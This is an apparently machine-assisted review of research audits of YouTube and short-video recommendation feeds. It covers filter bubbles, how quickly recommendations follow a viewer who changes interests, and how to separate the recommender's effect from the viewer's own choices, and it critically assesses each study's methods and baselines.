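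*From institutional journalism to political extremes* was published in 2026, but its bots collected data on YouTube's French news section from January to April 2022. They started every session without a watch history.

Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, tested whether reading news on other websites also affects YouTube's recommendations. Google can observe visits to many sites through its advertising and analytics tools. The team's bots read 20 news articles a day for five days and then recorded their YouTube homepages. The researchers measured how closely the recommended videos resembled claims that fact-checkers had rated false up to October 2025.

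In Chrome, which allowed tracking, similarity to false claims rose by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. It didn't rise in Brave, a browser that blocks tracking. The increase is tiny and may reflect a shared topic rather than misinformation, since an accurate report on an election also resembles false claims about it.

Chouaki and colleagues also found that YouTube's homepage showed no recommendations until a bot had watched at least one video, so they had every bot watch a sports video first and used the resulting homepage as the baseline. In 2022, Le Merrer and colleagues could still record hundreds of recommendations before their bots had watched anything. Researchers who want a base rate for the homepage now have to choose a first video, and the results with children's channels suggest that even one video may influence what they measure.

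## How long does the effect last when the viewer changes course?

After people tire of a hobby or stop believing a conspiracy theory, they may still get recommendations based on the old interest. To measure how long this lasts, researchers have a bot watch one kind of video, switch it to another, and record how the recommendations change. The main experiments of this kind on YouTube date from 2021 to early 2023, and their estimates range from one video to more than 90 after the switch.

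### Far-right viewers who turn to moderate videos

Hosseinmardi and colleagues based their bots on real people. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, gave them desktop browsing records from October 2021 to December 2022 for a representative panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers took stretches of 120 consecutive videos from these viewers' records and found 144, from 90 people, with heavy far-right viewing. They counted a video as far right if its channel's political score was more than two standard deviations to the right of the average.

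The forgetting-time experiment, which ran in early 2023, used 44 of these histories. Bots logged in to Google accounts and watched the same videos in the same order, playing each one for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes. After 30 videos for some bots and 120 for others, each bot switched to the history of a randomly chosen viewer of moderate news. The 120-video bots also served as a control, because they were still copying far-right viewers while the 30-video bots were watching moderate videos.

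Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar's recommendations became indistinguishable from those a moderate viewer would get, and far-right videos disappeared from it after 30 to 40. The longer viewing history made almost no difference.

The homepage started out less partisan but changed more slowly. The earlier results, a neutral average after about 30 videos and a few far-right videos left after 90, were for the short history. After the long history, the average was still falling when the experiment ended, 120 videos after the switch.

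The sidebar depends mainly on the video now playing, so it would change as soon as a bot opened a moderate video, even if the bot's far-right history kept its full influence. Much of the sidebar's rapid change may therefore reflect the new video rather than a loss of that influence. The remaining difference from a moderate viewer's sidebar disappeared within about 30 videos, which is better evidence that the history's influence faded.

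The far-right videos left on the homepage are also hard to interpret, because a moderate viewer's homepage may include a few too. But that can't explain why the homepage changed more slowly after a longer viewing history. This difference is good evidence that earlier viewing still affected the homepage dozens of videos later.

### From conspiracy videos to rebuttals

A viewer can also change sides on the same subject. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested this with false claims about 9/11, the moon landing, aircraft trails ("chemtrails"), a flat earth and vaccines. The study ran ten bots for each topic between March 2 and 31, 2021. Each bot watched 40 videos promoting the claim and then 40 debunking it, playing up to 30 minutes of each video. The bots recorded the sidebar and homepage after every video and ran five searches after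 every second one.

The team labelled the search results and part of the sidebar results by hand. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) added the homepage results, which they labelled with software trained on the hand-labelled videos. This is also the audit by Podrouzek, Gavornik and Bielikova, who belong to the same team.

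The researchers scored each video promoting misinformation +1, each debunking video −1 and each neutral video 0. The average score of search results fell from −0.39 at the start to −0.42 after the promoting videos and −0.46 after the debunking ones. Search had therefore formed no misinformation bubble for the debunking videos to undo.

The sidebar responded more, but only for some topics. For 9/11, videos promoting misinformation rose from 14% of the top ten recommendations to 43%, then fell to 13%. For vaccines, they rose from 2% to 13% and then disappeared. The sidebar score didn't worsen significantly for the other three topics.

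The return to 13% for 9/11 doesn't prove that the old history had lost its influence. The bots recorded the starting 14% beside promoting videos and the final 13% beside debunking ones. A new account might get far less than 13% beside a debunking video, which would mean the old history still had some effect. To test this, the team would have needed new accounts that watched only the debunking videos.

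The homepage doesn't have this problem because it has no current video. The table shows the share of its top ten recommendations that promoted or debunked false claims at the start, after the 40 promoting videos, and after the 40 debunking ones.

| Topic | Promoting videos | Debunking videos |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 3% → 19% → 15% | 18% → 16% → 15% |
| Chemtrails | 2% → 10% → 1% | 26% → 16% → 41% |
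| Flat earth | 2% → 10% → 4% | 12% → 16% → 41% |
| Moon landing | 2% → 2% → 2% | 16% → 18% → 36% |
| Vaccines | 4% → 10% → 3% | 25% → 36% → 57% |

For 9/11, the share of promoting videos fell only from 16 points above its starting level to 12 points above it. At that rate the excess would halve about every 96 videos, but the decline is small enough to be due to chance. The share of debunking videos didn't rise either, so YouTube may have had fewer suitable rebuttals to recommend, or may not have connected them with the videos the bots were watching.

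For most topics, the scores improved sharply after the first debunking video. Srba and colleagues attribute this to a sudden increase in recommended debunking videos, while videos promoting misinformation declined gradually. Because the score combines the two, it can improve while the system still recommends misinformation.

On the flat-earth bots' homepages, the share of recommended videos that either promoted or debunked the false claim rose from 14% at the start to 26% after the bots watched promoting videos, and to 45% after they watched debunking ones. Watching rebuttals may therefore take a viewer out of a filter bubble of one viewpoint but concentrate their recommendations further on the same subject.

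Small differences in the table may be due to labelling errors. In tests, the software correctly labelled only 65% of promoting videos and mislabelled 9% of debunking videos as promoting. Because the homepage had so many debunking videos, such errors could explain the 4% of promoting videos that remained for flat earth, but not the 15% that remained for 9/11.

### Fifteen conspiracy videos, then fifteen others

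Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, found that a change in recommendations was much harder to reverse than to produce. In the first week of May 2021, they ran 20 bots on new Google accounts and recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations after every video. As a baseline, five bots watched 15 videos unrelated to conspiracies. Another five watched 15 randomly chosen conspiracy videos. The other ten began with five conspiracy videos and then picked likely conspiracy videos from YouTube's recommendations, half from the sidebar and half from the homepage.

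All three conspiracy groups soon got many more conspiracy recommendations than the baseline group. Conspiracy videos reached 42% of recommendations for bots that watched random conspiracy videos and 46% for those that used the sidebar. For bots that used the homepage, the share reached 58% after seven videos and then varied between 46% and 60%.

These 15 bots then watched 15 videos that weren't about conspiracies. The share of conspiracy recommendations fell slowly and stayed significantly above the baseline at most steps. With only five bots in each group, small differences would rarely be significant, so the remaining gap must have been large. The difference most often stopped being significant for the bots that had watched random conspiracy videos.

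Some of the asymmetry between forming the bubble and leaving it comes from using new accounts. Suppose a recommender gives every past video equal weight. The first conspiracy video makes up 100% of a new account's history. After 15 conspiracy videos, the viewer has to watch 15 other videos to reduce the conspiracy share to half, and 45 in total to reduce it to a quarter. Recommendations would change quickly at first and slowly afterwards, even though the recommender treats conspiracy videos like any others.

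If YouTube weighted every watched video equally, the effect of a longer history would fade more slowly, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues found on the homepage. But half the effect of a 30-video history would also remain after 30 new videos, and by then the homepage in their study was already neutral on average. So YouTube probably gave recent videos more weight, at least in 2023.

### Moving between political camps

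The largest experiment of this kind ran from December 13, 2022 to January 3, 2023 and used 360 new accounts on 36 phones. In *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) had each account watch 30 videos from one of six political classes and then 30 from a newly assigned class. They counted an account as having "escaped" its old class once its homepage showed more videos from the new class than from the old one, and kept doing so for the rest of the second 30 videos.

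Accounts trained on far-right videos escaped after 1.2 videos on average. Those trained on left-wing videos took 18 on average to escape to the centre, the far left or the "anti-woke" class, and never escaped to the right or far right within 30. Moving from far left to far right took 29 videos, while the reverse took two.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that left-wing bubbles are harder to leave. However, their test depends on how readily YouTube recommends the new class of video as well as how quickly the old class fades. Among the political videos recommended to new accounts, 42% were left-wing, 6% were right-wing and hardly any were far-right. To pass the test, an account moving from left to far right must get more far-right recommendations than left-wing ones, even though YouTube rarely recommends far-right videos and recommends left-wing videos to almost everyone. The account could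 therefore fail even if YouTube had discarded its old history.

In a final stage, the accounts watched the top homepage recommendation 30 times in a row. Most accounts that had started with centrist videos ended up with centrist recommendations again, even though they had since watched 30 videos from their newly assigned class. This could be a lasting effect of the first 30 videos, but accounts with other histories also tended to move towards the centre.

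### Do the results conflict?

The four experiments used different amounts of viewing and different tests of whether the old interest had disappeared from the recommendations. The table compares their results for the homepage.

| Experiment | Old videos, then new | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srba and colleagues, March 2021 | 40, then 40 | Return to the starting score | Passed for four topics, but not for 9/11 |
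| Schellingerhout and colleagues, May 2021 | 15, then 15 | No significant difference from the baseline bots | Usually failed |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2023 | 30, then 30 | More of the new class than the old | Passed after 1 to 29 videos, or not at all |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, early 2023 | 30 or 120, then 90 or 120 | Neutral average score, and no far-right videos | Neutral after about 30 (short history), but a few far-right videos after 90 |

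A single homepage could produce several of these results. Suppose conspiracy videos make up 40% of it when the viewer switches to a new kind of video, their base rate is 5%, and the excess halves with every ten new videos the viewer watches. Suppose too that the new kind has the same base rate and gains whatever share the conspiracy videos lose. The new kind becomes more common than conspiracy videos after ten videos, so the viewer has escaped by Ibrahim and colleagues' test. After 15, conspiracy videos still make up 17% of the homepage, more than three times their base rate, and Schellingerhout and colleagues would probably call the effect persistent. After 40, they make up 7%, and the effect looks nearly gone.

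Researchers therefore reached different conclusions about how easy the effect is to escape mostly because they measured it at different times and counted different things. Steady halving can't explain all the results, though. In this example, the excess would be less than a tenth of a point after 90 videos, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues still found an effect of a long history on the homepage at that stage. The influence of old viewing may fall quickly at first and then linger at a low level.

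The topic also matters. The 9/11 and chemtrails bots watched the same number of videos on the same dates and were tested the same way, yet after 40 rebuttals the misinformation had almost disappeared from only one group's homepage. A single forgetting time for all of YouTube would hide such differences.

The bots also changed course in different ways. Tomlein and colleagues' bots kept watching videos about the same claim, so their results can't show how long flat-earth videos would stay on the homepage of someone who switched to cookery. Schellingerhout and colleagues' bots stopped watching conspiracy videos altogether. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots switched to watching everything in another person's viewing history, including any music or sport, which gave YouTube many new interests to draw on.

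### Months of viewing in a few days

Bots watch videos far faster than people do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched about 90 videos in 28 to 30 hours. If YouTube gives less weight to videos watched long ago, the effect of a bot's old history will last for more videos than a person's would, because less time passes as the bot watches them. The same is true if some parts of the recommender update only once a day.

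A forgetting time of 30 videos can also mean a long time for someone who watches few videos. Someone who watched 140 videos in 15 months, the minimum for Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample, would need more than three months to watch 30. However, this counts only desktop viewing, and many people watch much more.

Other features of the experiments probably make the effect of earlier viewing look shorter-lived than it is. The bots switched completely, while people often change their habits gradually and still sometimes click on the old kind of video. Even the long far-right histories contained only about 120 videos, whereas a committed viewer may have watched thousands.

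### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These YouTube results may no longer hold. In 2025, the input to YouTube's PLUM had room for only about 100 watches, so about 100 new videos would replace all the old ones. The ranking stage may still use older viewing, however, so the effect of old videos could last longer. For TikTok, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

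Recent tests of viewers changing course have focused on short-video feeds. In January 2026, *PersonaAct* reported its reversal test for two simulated viewers on three Chinese platforms, with 400 videos in each phase. The mix of categories changed most on Bilibili, where the divergence scores for the two viewers were 0.34 and 0.27. The scores were 0.29 and 0.11 on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and 0.27 and 0.24 on Kuaishou.

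For the first viewer on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of videos to 6.25%, and seven of the ten most common categories were new. Action-adventure games stayed at about 5%. *PersonaAct* treats the remaining categories as a sign that the viewer had not fully escaped the bubble, but a new account might get just as much comedy or gaming. Each score also covers all 400 videos after the reversal, so a feed that changed completely halfway through could score the same as one that changed partly at the start.

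*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok's recommendations don't reflect what a user has just done. On YouTube in 2021, by contrast, recommendations changed suddenly after a single rebuttal. If TikTok takes time to respond, any forgetting time measured there will include that delay. The same paper found that users' topics of interest change often, so changing course is an ordinary part of using TikTok.

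In Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 TikTok experiment, accounts first built up an interest in a topic, then signalled disinterest for 200 videos, either explicitly or only through their behaviour. Half of these accounts then started watching the topic again. Accounts without the interest, including a completely new one, ran at the same time to provide a current base rate. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each of three topics.

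A topic may vanish from the feed while the platform keeps a record of the old interest, so that a few videos are enough to bring it back. Forgetting time doesn't measure this kind of persistence, but it can show up when a viewer relapses. In the forgetting-time experiment on YouTube, the bots never deliberately returned to far-right videos, so the experiment couldn't show whether the old recommendations would have come back faster than they first appeared.

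## Do TikTok and other short-video feeds narrow what people see?

On a short-video feed, narrower recommendations lead directly to narrower viewing. If 60% of a YouTube homepage is gardening, the viewer can click on something else, but on a short-video feed with the same mix, they have to swipe through the gardening videos to reach the rest.

A feed also collects reactions quickly. *PersonaAct* recorded the phones of two people. One averaged 8 seconds per video and the other 22, or about 460 and 160 videos an hour. They liked only 6 or 7% of the videos, so nearly all the information about their tastes came from how long they watched.

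*Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Gao and Li, 2024) describes a risk that this design will narrow what people see. Viewers search and browse little, so the recommender learns their interests mainly from their reactions to videos it chose. It may find a few interests that get good reactions and miss the others. Exploration, which means showing videos unrelated to a viewer's known interests, can correct this. It disrupts viewing little on a feed because viewers can dismiss an unwanted video in a second. The design could therefore make feeds either narrower or broader than YouTube's homepage.

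### How strongly TikTok follows an interest

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots from American internet addresses between June 4 and August 18, 2024. Each bot simulated a user interested in gaming, food or both, and most watched between 2,000 and 3,500 videos over about a week. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the bot's assigned interests. If it did, the bot liked the video, rewatched it and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot skipped the video after 5 to 10% of its length.

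The share of matching videos rose sharply after an average of 66 videos for gaming bots and 140 for food bots. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos and 52% of the food bots' videos matched. (The counts for individual bots imply higher averages, about 75% and 64%, perhaps because they leave out videos without descriptions.)

TikTok removed the accounts meant to provide a neutral baseline, but the other bots can serve as a rough substitute. About 8% of the food bots' non-food videos were about gaming, and 7% of the gaming bots' non-gaming videos were about food. By that comparison, a bot's interest in a topic made it roughly eight times as common in its feed. These base rates imply that a gaming bot had seen only about six gaming videos before its feed changed, and a food bot about ten food videos.

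Bots with identical instructions had very different feeds. Gaming made up 53% of one gaming bot's videos and 92% of another's. The start date seems to have mattered. Gaming bots that started in June averaged 60% gaming videos, while those that started on July 7 or later averaged 86%. The food bots' average rose from 52% to 72%. TikTok may have changed its system during the summer, or the later accounts may have differed in some other way.

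These feeds were heavily concentrated on one interest, but the topic of one video had almost no influence on the topic of the next. After a gaming video, the next was about gaming 68.4% of the time, compared with 67% after any other video. The difference, the measure of stickiness introduced earlier, is only 0.01 for gaming and 0.06 for food.

Baumann and colleagues also report that the variety of hashtags declined over time. They measured variety as the number of different hashtags divided by the total number, and this ratio falls as any list grows longer, even without personalisation. Their comparison between bots is better evidence of narrowing. Bots that saw more matching videos tended to see a smaller variety of hashtags (correlation −0.92 for gaming bots).

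### When two interests compete

Fourteen of the bots responded in the same way to gaming and food videos, but eight of them got at least five times as many videos about one as about the other. One bot's videos were 91% gaming and 2% food, while another's were 81% food and less than 1% gaming.

Gaming dominated more feeds than food did, but food dominated three, so the topics themselves can't fully explain which one took over. The feedback loop may have amplified chance differences in the first few videos, as it does in the ten-video model. Someone who enjoys two subjects equally could then stop seeing videos about one of them without having rejected it.

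### Four polarising topics

The most recent large audit of TikTok, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), also involved competing interests. It ran 64 bots in September 2025 and four more in January 2026, all through American internet addresses. The topics were US politics, vaccines, climate change and the claim that the earth is flat. All but the last four bots also took one side on their topic.

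Each bot searched for its topic, watched 25 suitable videos in full, and liked and bookmarked them. After waiting a day, the September bots spent up to about an hour a day on the For You feed for 15 days. A language model classified each video from its description and an audio transcript. The bots watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their topic and stance, as well as cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison. They skipped everything else after a second or two.

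Half of the September bots began by watching 25 cooking videos as well as 25 on their polarising topic. Videos on the two topics soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but almost all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after three days made little difference.

The other half, eight bots, began with only the polarising topic. The table shows how many videos on each topic they were recommended in total.

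| Topic | Videos on the topic | How the feed developed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Rose quickly after the first day and stayed ahead of cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first, but cooking took over after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few at the start, then cooking gradually took over |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none at any time |

The paper's appendix gives lower totals, such as 3,010 for politics and 472 for flat earth, but ranks the topics in the same order.

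Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok steers viewers away from topics associated with misinformation and towards neutral ones. However, their bots liked every cooking video they saw, so the feed could have filled up with cooking simply because it followed their behaviour. Bots that skipped cooking videos would have shown whether the topics associated with misinformation disappear anyway.

The differences between topics are harder to dismiss, because all the bots followed the same rules. Popularity explains some of these differences. The most common cooking hashtags had about 178 million uses, compared with 31 million for US politics, 22 million for vaccines, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. But politics was only 1.4 times as popular as vaccines by this count, yet the bots got 40 times as many videos about politics as about vaccines. Climate change was twice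 as popular as flat earth but almost never appeared.

TikTok may restrict some of these topics. When the team prepared its searches, TikTok often showed a message that climate change was unavailable as a search topic. Alternatively, many of the vaccine videos may date from the pandemic, and a feed that favours recent videos would rarely show them. The bots also skipped videos that took the opposite side, which TikTok could have treated as a lack of interest in the whole topic.

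The political feeds showed signs of exploration. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of videos that matched the bots' interests dropped to about 20%, then recovered. A researcher who recorded the feed only on one of those evenings would have concluded that TikTok barely personalised it.

### Did the feed favour one side?

Bots that took one side in US politics mostly got videos from that side. This was equally true of left-wing and right-wing bots, and the share of same-side videos stayed roughly constant for 15 days. The labels recorded only which side a video took, so they can't show whether the videos on either side became more extreme.

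In January 2026, the four bots watched and liked political videos from both sides, but their recommendations leaned strongly left. On a scale from −1 (every political video opposes the right) to +1 (every one supports it), the recommendations moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days, which means the left-leaning share of political videos rose from about 85% to 90%.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may explain this result. Four bots are also a very small sample, since one of two equal interests can easily take over a feed. The lean may not last, either. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues that found a skew towards Republican content on TikTok during the 2024 presidential race.

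TikTok showed bots that favoured the flat-earth theory many videos supporting it, but bots that preferred to see it debunked got an average of only about eight videos on the subject. The bots that favoured the theory even got more debunking videos than the bots that preferred them. People who enjoy debunking videos may mostly watch other kinds of science or comedy, in which case TikTok would have little reason to connect those videos with flat earth.

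### Losing interest in a topic

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos to build up an interest. It then went through 200 videos on the feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each reached 45% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. An account that skipped everything got 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% betting, so cooking rose to about five times its base rate and betting to about 30 times.

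The team then copied a cooking account's viewing history to several new accounts, which behaved differently for the next 200 videos:

| Behaviour towards cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Some accounts kept watching cooking videos, so the researchers could separate the effect of skipping them or marking them "Not Interested" from any general change in the feed. Most of the YouTube experiments could not do this. Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos, and "Not Interested" reduced it to about the level of an account with no history. These shares are averages over 200 videos, so they don't show how many cooking videos were still appearing at the end.

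Some accounts skipped a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. Cooking returned to the feed in all five runs, fitness in four of five and betting in two of five. Topics returned less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested".

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but the result doesn't prove that the old interest still affected TikTok's recommendations. They counted a relapse when an account got significantly more of the topic than one that was still rejecting it. That would happen even if the old interest had no effect, since any account that starts watching cookery videos is likely to get more of them. To test for an effect, the team would have needed new accounts that began watching the topic at the same time, to see whether it returned faster in the old accounts than it appeared in the new ones.

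### Two simulated viewers on Bilibili

*PersonaAct* (January 2026) provides direct evidence that the range of videos a viewer sees can shrink. Its two agents, each trained on one real person's viewing, started with new accounts on the Chinese platform Bilibili and watched 800 videos. The number of categories per 50 videos fell by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

No account with neutral behaviour ran alongside the agents, so part of the decline may have had other causes. For example, a platform may show new accounts an unusually wide mix of videos while it identifies their interests. The agents were also only rough copies of the people. For the second person, predicted viewing times were off by an average of 19 seconds, compared with an average viewing time of 22 seconds.

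*PersonaAct* links the second agent's steeper decline to that person's more polarised viewing habits. But there was only one agent per person, and identical gaming bots on TikTok differed by almost 40 percentage points, so the difference in decline could easily be chance.

Bilibili also had the highest escape score for both agents, but its lead over Kuaishou for the second agent (0.27 to 0.24) is too small to mean much without a test in which the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

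### Watch time on YouTube Shorts

On YouTube Shorts, even bots that showed an interest in a topic mostly got videos about something else. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) started from 4,000 videos about Russia or China and followed the feed for 50 videos from each. They do not say when they collected the data. The bots weren't logged in and cleared their cookies before each session, so their viewing history came only from that session.

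The team ran every session in two ways. In one, the bot watched each video for three seconds. In the other, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model judged the title to be. The model scored titles from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant). The next table gives the approximate average score per video, calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Topic | Three seconds each | Longer for relevant videos |
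|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Watch time alone doubled the relevance of videos for the broad Russian topic and more than doubled it for the Chinese one, but it had little effect for the two specific conflicts. A viewer interested in the South China Sea might have been getting more videos about China in general, which would count as relevant to the broad topic but not to the specific conflict.

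Dagtas and colleagues describe the result as a rapid narrowing of content, but they measured only relevance to the topic, not how varied the other videos were. Even at the highest average relevance, 0.32, at most about a third of the videos were relevant at all. Pecher and colleagues report that another 2025 study of Shorts, by Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, found that recommendations moved quickly from political subjects to entertainment. Neither finding shows a filter bubble around the topic the viewer chose, although a feed could also become narrow by filling up with entertainment.

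### What real people's records show

Bots like and follow far more consistently than people, so records from real users are an important check on studies that use bots. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the donated histories of 220 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalised if the user's earlier behaviour could explain it, for example if the user had liked or finished one of the previous 50 videos and the new video shared a hashtag with it.

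By this test, a little over half of the videos were personalised, but some videos pass by chance. When the researchers swapped videos between users at random, 20% still passed. For bots that behaved randomly on TikTok between December 28, 2022 and January 17, 2023, the figure was 31%. The team concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30 to 50% of videos. A simple correction for chance gives a similar estimate. If 20% of unpersonalised videos pass, an observed share of 50% implies that about 38% are really personalised.

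The share stayed fairly stable after the first 100 videos, so the feeds didn't become steadily more personalised. A highly personalised feed can still be broad, because a user with 20 interests could see videos about all of them.

Vombatkere and colleagues found that users with the most personalised feeds liked and followed more than others did. This agrees with the bot study by Boeker and Urman (2022), in which following had the strongest effect and liking the second strongest. However, Vombatkere and colleagues used likes and follows to help determine whether a video was personalised, so their method accounts for some of the agreement. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* used more than 100 bots to show that watch time alone could lead TikTok to show an account large amounts of content about depression. Both bot studies belong to an early group of TikTok audits whose results later researchers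 struggled to reproduce.

Two studies of Chinese platforms followed far more people for longer. *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used Kuaishou's records of 569,975 people who joined on January 1, 2021. The videos shown to these users became more varied over the first two months. Variety then generally declined for the rest of the year, although entropy, one measure of variety, stayed stable for the most active users. People watched a narrower range of videos than Kuaishou showed them.

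Sukiennik and colleagues examined a year of records from 400,000 users of a large Chinese platform, with each video sorted into broad, medium and fine categories. Over the year, users saw fewer of the 58 broad categories, more of the 326 medium ones, and about the same number of fine ones. For example, a user might have stopped seeing films and music but seen more kinds of games. Whether the feed narrowed therefore depends on which category level is measured.

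All the users in each study joined on the same day, so the effect of account age is impossible to separate from changes in the platform or its videos during the year. The number of categories someone sees can also fall simply because they use the app less.

Neither study reports how many users saw a narrower range of content over time and how many saw a wider one. Li and colleagues give averages for groups of users. Sukiennik and colleagues report the proportion of users in a filter bubble each week, but they compare each user with the median, as *SimTok* does, so we can't tell from that proportion whether everybody's range shrank.

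*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) also compares users with the median. Over seven days, the proportion of users in a bubble stayed stable among those who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. When people watch so few videos, watching one or two fewer would noticeably reduce the number of categories they see, so the rise is weak evidence that the recommender narrowed what they saw.

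### Are these feeds stickier than YouTube?

The available experiments do not show that short-video feeds keep viewers on similar content more than YouTube's long-form recommendations do. The closest comparison is between TikTok's feed and YouTube's homepage, which both rely heavily on a viewer's history.

| | YouTube homepage | TikTok feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share taken by one strong interest | 58% for children's videos (2022) | 52% for food and 67% for gaming (2024) |
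| Viewing before the main change | Up to 3 videos, or 15 minutes | 66 to 140 videos, or about 30 to 60 minutes |
| After the viewer changes course | Average political score neutral after about 30 videos (early 2023, short history) | Cooking at 16% over 200 skipped videos, compared with 30.5% for accounts that kept watching |

The shares are similar, and the other differences come largely from how researchers ran the tests. The YouTube bots chose children's videos from the start and watched each for five minutes, while the TikTok bots had to wait for suitable videos to appear. If we count only videos that matched the interest being tested, TikTok's feed changed after about six to ten of them and YouTube's homepage after three or fewer.

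The figures for changing course are even less comparable. The YouTube bots watched hundreds of minutes of new material. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts skipped each video within two seconds, so they could get through 200 videos in a few minutes and gave TikTok no new interest to replace cooking.

Some of YouTube's anonymous "up next" chains in 2019, such as those about cars, were much more likely to stay on the same topic from one video to the next than TikTok's feed was in 2024.

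The clearest difference between short-video feeds and YouTube is how many videos people see. At 160 videos an hour, a feed that is two-thirds gaming shows more than 100 gaming videos. Someone watching ten-minute videos on YouTube would see at most six gaming videos in that hour.

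## How much of the narrowing comes from the recommender and how much from the viewer?

If two-thirds of someone's feed is gaming videos, TikTok may have narrowed what they watch, or they might have watched little else anyway. To tell which, researchers need to know what that person would have watched with different recommendations. They can't observe this, so they use a baseline as a substitute and compare the person's actual viewing with it. The answer depends heavily on which baseline they choose.

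### Narrower than what?

Suppose a sidebar lists 20 videos. A fresh account gets one far-right video among them, and an account with a far-right history gets eight. One viewer picks at random, while another is nine times as likely to pick any given far-right video as any given other video. These invented numbers determine the chance that the next video watched is far right:

| Recommendations | Viewer who picks at random | Viewer who prefers far-right videos |
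|---|---|---|
| Fresh account (1 in 20) | 5% | 32% |
| Far-right history (8 in 20) | 40% | 86% |

For the viewer who prefers far-right videos, personalisation raises the chance of picking one by 54 percentage points, from 32% to 86%. When both viewers get the personalised list, preference raises the chance by 46 points, from 40% to 86%. These effects add up to 100 points, but the difference between the lowest and highest chances is only 81. Preference has a larger effect when the list contains more far-right videos, and both figures include that extra increase. So there is no single correct way to divide the narrowing between recommender and viewer.

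A fresh account is the natural baseline for measuring a filter bubble, but it is a noisy one. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, on average only 11% of the videos in two control accounts' combined feeds appeared in both, and the overlap ranged from 2% to 28% across pairs.

A time-ordered feed lists new posts from the accounts a person follows. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' ranked feeds on Twitter, before it became X, with their time-ordered feeds at the same moment. The comparison isolates the effect of ranking, but recommendations may already have influenced whom people follow.

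*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment on X in which researchers randomly gave active users a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. Switching to the ranked feed made people's political opinions more conservative, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. People had begun following conservative activists while using the ranked feed and kept following them after leaving it. YouTube subscriptions could work the same way.

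A random feed avoids this problem but may offer little that the viewer wants. The remaining baseline is what the same person would watch without recommendations. It is the most relevant one for separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's, but it is rarely available because most regular users have been getting recommendations for years.

### What people watched over months

The largest panel study, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), used desktop browsing records from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019. It divided about 21 million video views into sessions, which are runs of YouTube visits without a long gap. If recommendations led people to the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a session goes on. In sessions of at least 20 videos, the share of far-right videos stayed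 almost level and was slightly higher near the beginning. Longer sessions also contained a smaller share of every kind of political video.

This is good evidence against a rabbit hole within a single session, at least for the average viewer, but weaker evidence against a filter bubble. Four in five sessions had only one video, which may well have come from a homepage that matched the viewer's history. A bubble formed this way could grow from one session to the next without any change within a session.

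The researchers also recorded which page people had visited just before each video. For far-right videos, it was another YouTube video 36% of the time and an outside website 41% of the time. They grouped the homepage with search and outside websites, rather than with recommendations from other videos, but the homepage is full of recommendations too. If we add its 8%, recommendations could have led directly to as many as 44% of far-right views. Far-right viewing didn't depend unusually heavily on recommendations, since the same calculation gives 41% for centrist videos and 51% for left-leaning ones.

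People who mainly watched far-right political channels on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people bring their preferences to YouTube. That is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if YouTube had introduced some viewers to ideas they then pursued elsewhere.

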